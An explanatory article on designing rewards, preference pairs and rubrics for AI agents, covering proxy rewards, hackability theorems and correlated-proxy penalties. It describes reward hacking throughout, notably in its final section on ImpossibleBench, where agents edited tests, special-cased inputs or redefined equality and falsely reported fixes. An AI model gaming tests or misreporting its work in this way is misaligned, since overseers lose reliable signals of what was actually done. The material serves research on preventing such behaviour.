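# Designing rewards and preference pairs for AI agents without overly narrow criteria

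## Agents, rewards and preference pairs

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Many current agents are language models with access to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. Developers improve these agents by scoring their attempts and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score may come from a formula, from comparisons between attempts, or from a checklist. Choosing that score is called reward design, and it is difficult because an agent learns whatever its score measures, and few scores measure everything that matters in a task.

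Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the difficulty with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the robot to put the mug in the right place within a certain time, without breaking it or anything around it. They call this the ideal specification. The design specification is the formula the designer writes, for instance one that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong location. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. The example formula has no term for the mug's condition, so the robot would lose no reward for cracking the mug if it still set it down on time and in the right place. Researchers call the reward used in training a proxy reward, to distinguish it from what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

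### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning treats the interaction between an agent and its environment (everything the agent acts upon) as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment changes in response. The policy is the rule, learned in training, that the agent uses to choose its next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible action. In a language-model agent, the model's parameters determine those probabilities. A trajectory is the full step-by-step record of what the agent observed and did in one attempt.

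The reward function turns what happens in an attempt into numbers. The return is the sum of those numbers over the trajectory, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.95 after five steps and as 0.67 after forty. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, but it also favours quick attempts, regardless of why they were quick. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

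*TAPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, describes the typical reward in agent tasks as a signal of success or failure at the end of an attempt. This is called an outcome reward, whereas a process reward scores individual steps along the way. An outcome reward can have several parts. The one in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a weighted sum that gives the most weight to task completion and also includes properties such as adherence to a style guide or the use of specific tools.

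Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, shows how a number at the end of an attempt changes later behaviour. The policy makes several attempts at the same task. A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, applies the criteria and gives each attempt a reward. Training then computes an advantage for each attempt, as Li and colleagues set out:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_r}$$

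where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. (The full formula adds a tiny constant below the line to avoid division by zero.) If an attempt did better than average, the update makes the actions in it more probable in the same circumstances. If it did worse, the update makes them less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes gradual.

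Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a poor step in a successful attempt along with the good ones. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group about which attempt was better.

### One task, four attempts

Suppose a coding agent receives a software project in which one test fails. The test gives the text "7 March 2026" to a date parser, the part of the program that turns written dates into a standard form, and checks whether the right date comes back. The agent's instruction is to make the test pass. Four trajectories are possible, among others:

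- Trajectory A repairs the parser so that it reads dates in this format, and reports the repair.
- Trajectory B edits the test so that it accepts the parser's wrong result, and reports that the bug is fixed.
- Trajectory C adds code that recognises the exact text in the test and returns the expected date. It reports that the parser now handles the format.
- Trajectory D finds no fix, says so and stops, leaving the project as it was.

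If "test passes" is the only criterion, A, B and C each earn 1 and D earns 0. But the person who set the task also cares about other task-relevant factors, meaning anything about an attempt that should change a judgement of how good it was. This task has at least four others: whether other dates in the same format parse, whether the program's existing behaviour is kept, whether the agent left the tests unchanged, and whether its report is true.

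| Trajectory | Test passes | Other dates parse | Existing behaviour kept | Tests untouched | Report true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repairs the parser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: edits the test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: recognises the test's input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: finds no fix, says so, stops | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the test result is the whole reward, the group's average is 0.75, and GRPO gives A, B and C each an advantage of about +0.58 and D about −1.73. Training would then reinforce editing the test as strongly as repairing the parser, and it would most strongly discourage D, the only attempt that failed honestly. Discounting could make this worse. If B took five steps and A took forty, a discount factor of 0.99 would give B a return of 0.95 and A a return of 0.67.

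If the reward is the share of the five columns that an attempt satisfies, A earns 1.0, B earns 0.4, and C and D earn 0.6 each. The average is 0.65, so only A stands above it and only A's actions become more likely. C and D tie, although a maintainer has good reason to prefer D, since C hides a gap that D discloses. After listing the relevant factors, the designer still has to decide how much each should count.

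Established coding benchmarks already cover part of the table. SWE-bench asks models to resolve real problems reported in open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that an edit must pass two sets of tests: those that failed before the change and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. The second set corresponds to "existing behaviour kept", but neither set checks whether the agent's report is true.

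### Three ways to state what is wanted

Designers have three main ways to put their wishes into a form that training can use: a written reward, preference pairs and a rubric.

A written reward is a rule that a program can apply, such as "1 if the test passes, otherwise 0". It takes little effort to apply, is consistent, and suits tasks with a checkable result, but many tasks have no such result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must scramble an egg. The designer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often lead to behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted.

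A preference pair consists of two attempts at the same task, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Such pairs are appealing because, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. They trained a reward model to predict the answers, and trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

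Turning choices into numbers requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the version given by the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a hidden positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength of an attempt is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, the chance that a person prefers attempt $x$ to attempt $y$ becomes

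$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two attempts with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Training a reward model means adjusting its rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

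*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses the policy to define the reward in this formula. The reward of an attempt becomes a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the attempt's probability under the policy divided by its probability under a fixed reference policy. Training then adjusts the policy directly so that the formula predicts the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop.

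The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a pair doesn't show whether either attempt was good. If the labeller has to choose between trajectories B and C, one becomes the preferred example even though neither fixed the parser. Christiano and colleagues reduced this problem by letting people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as an even split, or as impossible to compare, in which case they dropped the pair. The label also leaves out the reasons for the choice. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things a reward model compresses into one number.

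A rubric keeps those reasons apart by listing weighted criteria, which the grader judges separately and then combines into a score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, where no single check can establish that an answer is good. They point out that a reward for passing a test is a rubric with one item. The table above can be used as a rubric too, with each of its five columns as an item. Rubrics can also help where a correct answer exists, because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind the answer, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) observes.

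A score in any of these forms can cover much or little of the task. A written reward can have many terms. A labeller who sees only the test results will rate A and B as equal and prefer both to D, giving the same ranking as the one-item reward.

### How a criterion goes wrong

A narrow criterion checks one sign of success and omits other relevant factors, or it requires the agent to do the task in one particular way. A criterion can also reward something irrelevant to the task. These faults need different fixes.

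Leaving out a relevant factor lets bad attempts score well, as B and C do when only the test counts. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a paper on medical benchmarks, describes this fault as omitting "a checkable requirement implied by the prompt", which leaves the grader no criterion for assessing it. The fault is also common in software tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the benchmark described above, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken in some way. One recurring problem was low-coverage tests, which an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named this fault more often than any other in 9.4% of the tasks, while a parallel review by AI agents under human supervision put the share at 4.1%. The audit concerned evaluation, but a developer who used the same tests as a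 reward could train an agent to produce incomplete fixes.

A different problem arises when a score depends on an irrelevant feature. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on preferences tend to rely on superficial features such as response length or formatting quirks. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants and trained on the résumés of people it had hired before. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés containing words such as "women's". In the parser task, a grader that gave marks for a confident tone would place B's false report above D's true one.

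Requiring one route when several would work causes good attempts to fail. Suppose the date test also required the repair to use a function with a particular name, which the instructions never mentioned. Trajectory A could repair the parser perfectly and still receive no reward. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that 35.5% of 138 audited tasks had tests that enforced specific implementation details and rejected many working solutions. OpenAI audited only problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, so the figure does not describe the whole benchmark. Such tests exist because programmers often write tests to confirm one specific change, as OpenAI observed in the later audit, and don't intend them as a standard for every possible solution. Some tasks do need a specific route. For example, a reward for using a specific tool is reasonable if the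 project needs that tool for security reasons, but too narrow if any tool would work.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes part of this distinction from educational measurement, where an exam can cover too little of its subject or let something outside the subject affect the marks. The paper lists nine ways a rubric can fail, including missing criteria, misalignment and rigidity. The researchers planted known faults in expert-written rubrics and trained a classifier to identify each fault from measurements of the rubric. Misalignment and rigidity were one of the few pairs it often confused.

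A criterion can also be too vague to apply. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives rubric writers the example "the response must be accurate", and recommends criteria that are plainly true or false, such as a requirement to list exactly three examples. Two graders could give trajectory A opposite marks under a criterion like "the fix is clean", and the reward would depend on the grader as much as on the attempt. But a precise criterion can be too narrow, as when it requires exactly three examples for a task that could be done with two. For the date parser, "the parser returns the correct date for twenty further dates in the same format" is specific enough for any grader to check, and it leaves the agent free to choose how to fix the parser.

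## Why optimising some of the factors damages the rest

A reward can improve a factor it omits. For example, an agent rewarded only for making a failing date-parser test pass may repair the parser, which makes other dates parse too. The reward harms the omitted factor when the two factors compete for the same effort or resources, or when some action improves the rewarded factor but worsens the omitted one. Economists studied this competition in human employment long before anyone trained language-model agents.

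### Paying for the duty that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to teach the narrow skills on the test instead of encouraging curiosity and practising written and spoken communication. Piece rates in a factory carry the same risk, because workers can raise their output by letting quality slip or neglecting the machines.

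In their model a worker divides effort among several duties, and the effort has a personal cost. The employer pays a wage that rises in a straight line with measured performance. Suppose the employer can measure duty 1 but not duty 2, and the worker is indifferent to risk. If the worker puts some effort into both duties, the best rate of pay for duty 1 is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

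$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each duty. $C_{22}$ is the rate at which extra effort on duty 2 gets harder as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is the rate at which it gets harder as the worker does more of duty 1. If the duties don't interact, $C_{12}$ is zero and the best pay rate for duty 1 is its full value, $B_1$. If both benefits are 1 and the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.8, the best rate drops to 0.2. If $C_{12}$ is negative, work on one duty makes the other easier, and the best rate is higher than $B_1$.

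In an extreme case, a customer renovating a home can measure whether the work is finished on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if the unmeasured duties get no attention, and that the contractor can shift effort freely between duties. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed, because no other duty earns a bonus. A fixed wage does better, assuming also that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the customer asks.

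### What happens to a factor the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can tell a robot only part of what they want. The person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. A resource constraint limits which combinations are feasible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The robot receives a proxy that depends on fewer than $L$ attributes and rises with each of them. It then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

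In the smallest version of the problem, a robot divides ten units of resource between two attributes, $x$ and $y$. The true value is $\ln x + \ln y$, so each additional unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before. The proxy counts only $x$, and the robot starts with 2 units in $x$ and 8 in $y$.

| Units in x (the proxy) | Units in y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
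| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The proxy and the true value rise together at first, so someone who saw only this stretch would conclude that the proxy worked. After the even split they diverge, and the last step in the table raises the proxy by 1% and lowers the true value by 4.6.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about this pattern. The first is that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could still trade a little of that attribute for more of a rewarded one. The second is that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, provided two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states with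 utility of at least $u$ must be compact, for every $u$). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second theorem holds regardless of which attributes are omitted and how the robot optimises.

The theorem's conditions matter in practice. Suppose something outside the robot's control keeps $y$ at 1 or more. The worst outcome is then $x = 9$ and $y = 1$, worth 2.20. This is a modest loss from the starting point, and a person who had started at $x = 0.5$ and $y = 9.5$, worth 1.56, would have gained. A coding agent without permission to edit the tests works under a similar limit. The theorem also doesn't apply if the true value is simply $x + y$, because every division of the ten units is then worth 10.

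These cases differ in what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the utility an attribute adds per unit of the constraint it uses up. In the table, it is $1/x$ for one attribute and $1/y$ for the other. The two are equal at the even split, but when $x$ is 9.9 and $y$ is 0.1, a small increase in $y$ adds 99 times as much utility as the same increase in $x$. Diminishing returns of this kind are common. The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy covered only revenue and engagement, total utility rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same happened with every other pair of attributes.

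A designer can also use sensitivity to choose which attributes an incomplete proxy should reward. If the robot wastes nothing, rewarding the attributes with the highest sensitivities raises true utility while the state stays close to where it started. In the example, rewarding $x$ raises true utility as $x$ goes from 2 to 5 and the other attribute falls from 8 to 5, but lowers it after that. The designer has to change the reward or stop the robot before the ranking of sensitivities changes.

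*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends the economists' argument to AI agents and drops the assumption that the agent cares only about the proxy. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The rest follows the designer's real priorities, which the agent has already absorbed. If a quality has true weight $w$ and the evaluation gives it weight $r$, the agent acts as if its weight were $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w$. If the evaluation misses the quality, $r = 0$ and the weight falls to $(1-\lambda)w$. Wang and Huang prove that an agent with limited effort never puts more into the missed qualities than the designer would choose, and typically puts in less.

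Their proof establishes the direction of the distortion for every value of $\lambda$ above zero, but the size of the distortion varies widely. In the ten-unit example, with every weight equal to 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent divides the units 6.7 to 3.3, and the true value is 3.10, close to the best possible 3.22. The true value falls to 2.11 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and to about zero at $\lambda = 0.99$. Reward hacking can therefore be inevitable, as Wang and Huang call it, and still cause a loss too small to notice.

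They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of all pairs interact, ten tools bring at least 19 qualities and fifty tools at least 295. With one check per tool, coverage falls from 53% to 17%. But this argument counts qualities without weighing them by importance, and a single test of the finished work can cover many interactions at once. The numbers give reason to expect gaps in the evaluation of an agent with many tools, but they are a poor estimate of how much harm those gaps will do.

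Including a factor at the wrong value can do as much harm as leaving it out. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a final goal worth a large reward $M$, but it then spends a very long time in a state worth nothing. It can also stay at an intermediate stage, where the true reward is −1 per step. Suppose the proxy reward at that stage is $M/20$ per step. The error is small compared with $M$, but the agent collects it at every step, so staying there for ever gives the highest average proxy reward, while the true average is −1.

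### When no improvement in the proxy can do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on diminishing returns. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a question that doesn't depend on them: can a designer choose a proxy so that no improvement in it ever makes things worse? They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

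$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, moving from one policy to the other would be an improvement by one measure and a deterioration by the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, because the omitted kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy includes. Their rule of thumb is that details are safe to omit if together they matter less than any single remaining detail.

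The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act with probabilities. One policy cleans only the attic, so it earns 1 by both the proxy and the owner's measure. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, so it earns 0.9 by the proxy and 1.9 by the owner's measure. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though the second is better by the owner's measure.

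Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward is always hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return, with two exceptions. Either at least one of the two rewards is trivial, so that every policy earns the same expected return, or the rewards are equivalent, so that they rank all policies in the same order. The proof applies to the set of all stochastic policies that choose actions according to the current state, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, but the theorem allows both.)

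The reason is that expected return is linear. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the number of times a policy can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

This is like a shopping bill, with rewards as prices and visit counts as quantities. Two reward functions are two price lists for the same goods. Suppose the true prices of two goods are 1 and 1, while the proxy prices are 1 and 0. Buying one more of the first and two fewer of the second raises the proxy bill by 1 and lowers the true bill by 1. Any two price lists allow an exchange like this, unless one is a positive multiple of the other or one has no effect on the bill. The environment limits the possible visit counts and so rules out some exchanges, but the same argument applies to the rest. A policy that can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction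 can make all the remaining exchanges.

The theorem still holds for the set of policies whose return is within some margin of the best, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, because each set contains policies that can be changed slightly in any way without leaving the set.

Skalse and colleagues show that when the set of policies is finite, every reward function has at least one partner that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to it. Gradually changing the reward until two differently ranked policies first tie produces such a partner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, any non-trivial reward rises steadily in one direction along the line, so any two such rewards either rank all the policies the same way or rank every pair with different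 visit counts in opposite orders.

Deterministic policies in a finite environment form a finite set, so the cleaning proxy was safe until the robot could act at random. Language-model agents usually sample their actions, which puts them closer to the theorem about stochastic policies, although a network's parameters may not allow every small adjustment to its behaviour. For infinite policy sets restricted in this way, Skalse and colleagues found one example with an interesting unhackable pair and one without.

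### Narrow tasks and broad values

Developers often hope to avoid specifying what people value by giving an agent a small job and a reward for that job alone. Skalse and colleagues argue that if this reward is a proxy for everything the person cares about, the theorem applies to it, and some policy does the job better while damaging something else. Taken at face value, this means that even a reward for washing dishes has to encode broad human values or risk being hacked. They think encoding those values may be intractable, and mention imitation learning and constraints as possible alternatives to maximising a reward. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

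The researchers themselves give reasons why this argument is weaker than it looks. A reward counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. Training may never come near either policy, and the difference in true reward between them may be tiny. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts a policy that would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to discover that policy and nobody would be harmed if it did. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out an unconditional guarantee that a narrow reward is safe, but it takes experiments to find out whether a particular narrow reward will cause trouble under a particular amount of training.

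### What happened as agents grew more capable

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, reports an early systematic set of such experiments. They used four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID-19 response, blood glucose management in diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They tested nine proxy rewards with three kinds of fault. Some proxies gave the right factors the wrong weights, some replaced a factor with a different concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time, and some measured the right thing over too small an area, such as speed only near a junction.

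They then varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, the precision of the available actions and the noise in the observations. More capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Optimising five of the nine proxies led to misaligned behaviour. In four cases the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed some threshold, because the agent switched to a different strategy.

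The traffic simulation, in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers, is an example of such a switch. The proxy is average speed, and in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But an automated car can also raise average speed by stopping on the slip road and blocking the vehicles behind it from joining the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway then moves freely, but the drivers on the slip road never arrive.

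In the ten-unit example the loss grows smoothly, so a designer who checked the true value occasionally could stop in time, but a sudden drop gives less warning. Most of the proxies were still positively correlated with the true reward, so checking the correlation in past data would not have revealed the problem either. These were small agents in simulators, trained years before current language-model agents, and the count of five in nine depends on which proxies the researchers wrote. The experiments show that greater capability can turn a serviceable proxy into a harmful one, but they don't provide a rate that a designer could apply to a new task.

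### How far a proxy can be pushed

Whether strongly optimising a proxy helps depends partly on how extreme its errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results on selecting options for a high proxy score. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, the top scorers are mostly good, and selecting harder keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, selection first stops helping and then does harm, because the highest-scoring options are the ones with the largest errors. Such errors are possible when an agent can find a way to fake the result.

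*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical reply to the hackability theorem. It argues that Skalse and colleagues' standard is too restrictive because hardly any real proxy could meet it. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in behaviour they are used to seeing, so the paper defines a good proxy relative to a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is $r$-correlated if, over the states and actions that the reference policy produces, its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

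The correlation between a proxy and the true reward depends on the reference policy as well as the proxy. The parser task from the previous section is an example, with the five-column score as the true reward. If the reference policy repairs the parser in 60% of attempts, gives up honestly in 35%, edits the test in 2% and recognises the test's input in 3%, the correlation between "test passes" and the true reward is 0.85. If all four trajectories are equally likely, the correlation is 0.13.

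Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a proxy is safe to optimise within a certain distance of the reference policy. They measure the distance between two policies' occupancy measures. An occupancy measure $\mu$ is the share of its time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. The distance is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

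Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the new policy's gains over the reference policy, in average reward per step, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.375 and no longer rules out a loss. The proof also implies that the proxy gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. At a correlation of 0.8, the bound is positive only if the proxy gain is more than 60% of that maximum. Weaker correlations make a positive bound harder to reach, since the proxy gain must be more than 87% of the maximum at 0.5 and more than 95% at 0.3.

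In language-model training, the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model compares the two models action by action, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues object to both the action-by-action comparison and the use of KL divergence. Small changes in each action can add up over a long task. If an agent's chance of making an irreversible mistake rises from 0.1% to 1% per step, its behaviour at any one step hardly changes, but the chance of at least one such mistake over forty steps rises from 4% to 33%. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. KL divergence also gives a relatively small penalty when rare behaviour becomes common. If a reference agent edits the tests in one attempt in a thousand and the trained agent does so in half, the KL divergence between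 those two frequencies is about 2.8, while the chi-squared divergence is about 249.

The comparison of penalties covered five settings. The first three were the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. In the fourth, a language model was trained against a small reward model, with a larger reward model as the true reward. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes on a simple grid and can raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

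| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
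| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

(For a language model that gives a single response, the action and occupancy versions of the penalty are the same.)

Without a penalty, training on the proxy produced a worse policy than the reference in every setting. With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy, training on the same proxy produced a better one. So a flawed reward can still be useful if training keeps the policy from moving too far from the reference. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the best result on the true reward, which a designer normally couldn't measure. The penalty also limits improvement. In the pandemic column, the policy improved a little on the reference but remained far from what training on the true reward achieved.

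Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the guarantee can miss improvements. In some environments they construct, a better policy exists by both measures, but the bound never rises above zero. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the method's worst-case guarantee weak. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable of all reward functions with the assumed correlation to the proxy. Across five environments, their policies had higher worst-case reward than those trained with the earlier method.

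Neither method protects in situations that the reference policy never reaches, because the correlation is undefined there and the true reward could be anything. If a reference agent never had write access to the tests, its record gives no evidence of what effect a test-only reward would have once the agent gets that access. A designer who grants that access has to measure the correlation again, on attempts in which the agent could have edited the tests.

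## What agents have done when only success was scored

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. Later evidence comes from language-model agents, and much of it concerns tasks they could not complete honestly.

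### Tests that no honest solution can pass

An ordinary coding benchmark can't show how often agents cheat, because a pass looks the same whether the agent repaired the program or tricked the test. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests so that no program could both pass them and follow the written specification. They told the agents to put the specification first, so any pass was a violation and the pass rate measured how often the agents cheated.

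The researchers altered the tests in two ways. A one-off alteration changes the expected result of a single test. In the date-parser task, the test might expect "7 March 2026" to come back as 8 March. A conflicting alteration keeps the correct test and adds another with a different answer, so the same text would have to return both 7 March and 8 March. For the software-engineering tasks, the researchers ran each altered test against the benchmark's own solution and the unchanged program, and discarded any test that either one passed. This left 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They added 103 hard algorithm problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Agents could read and edit the tests, although their instructions forbade changing them. They could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure.

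OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. The average across all models on those tasks was 38%. Cheating was much rarer on the algorithm problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

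The easier a SWE-bench task was in its original form, the more often agents cheated on the impossible version, so difficulty doesn't explain the cheating. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand the code before it can take even a shortcut.

Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, as trajectory B does in the parser task. Test editing made up more than 79% of their cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 also edited tests, but they used a wider range of methods. They wrote code that recognised the test's input (trajectory C), counted calls so that the same input could give different results, or redefined equality so that comparisons returned true. In one case GPT-5 made an error code equal to any string and explained in a code comment that this was to satisfy the tests. Making the tests read-only therefore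 helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, but it didn't prevent the other methods. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

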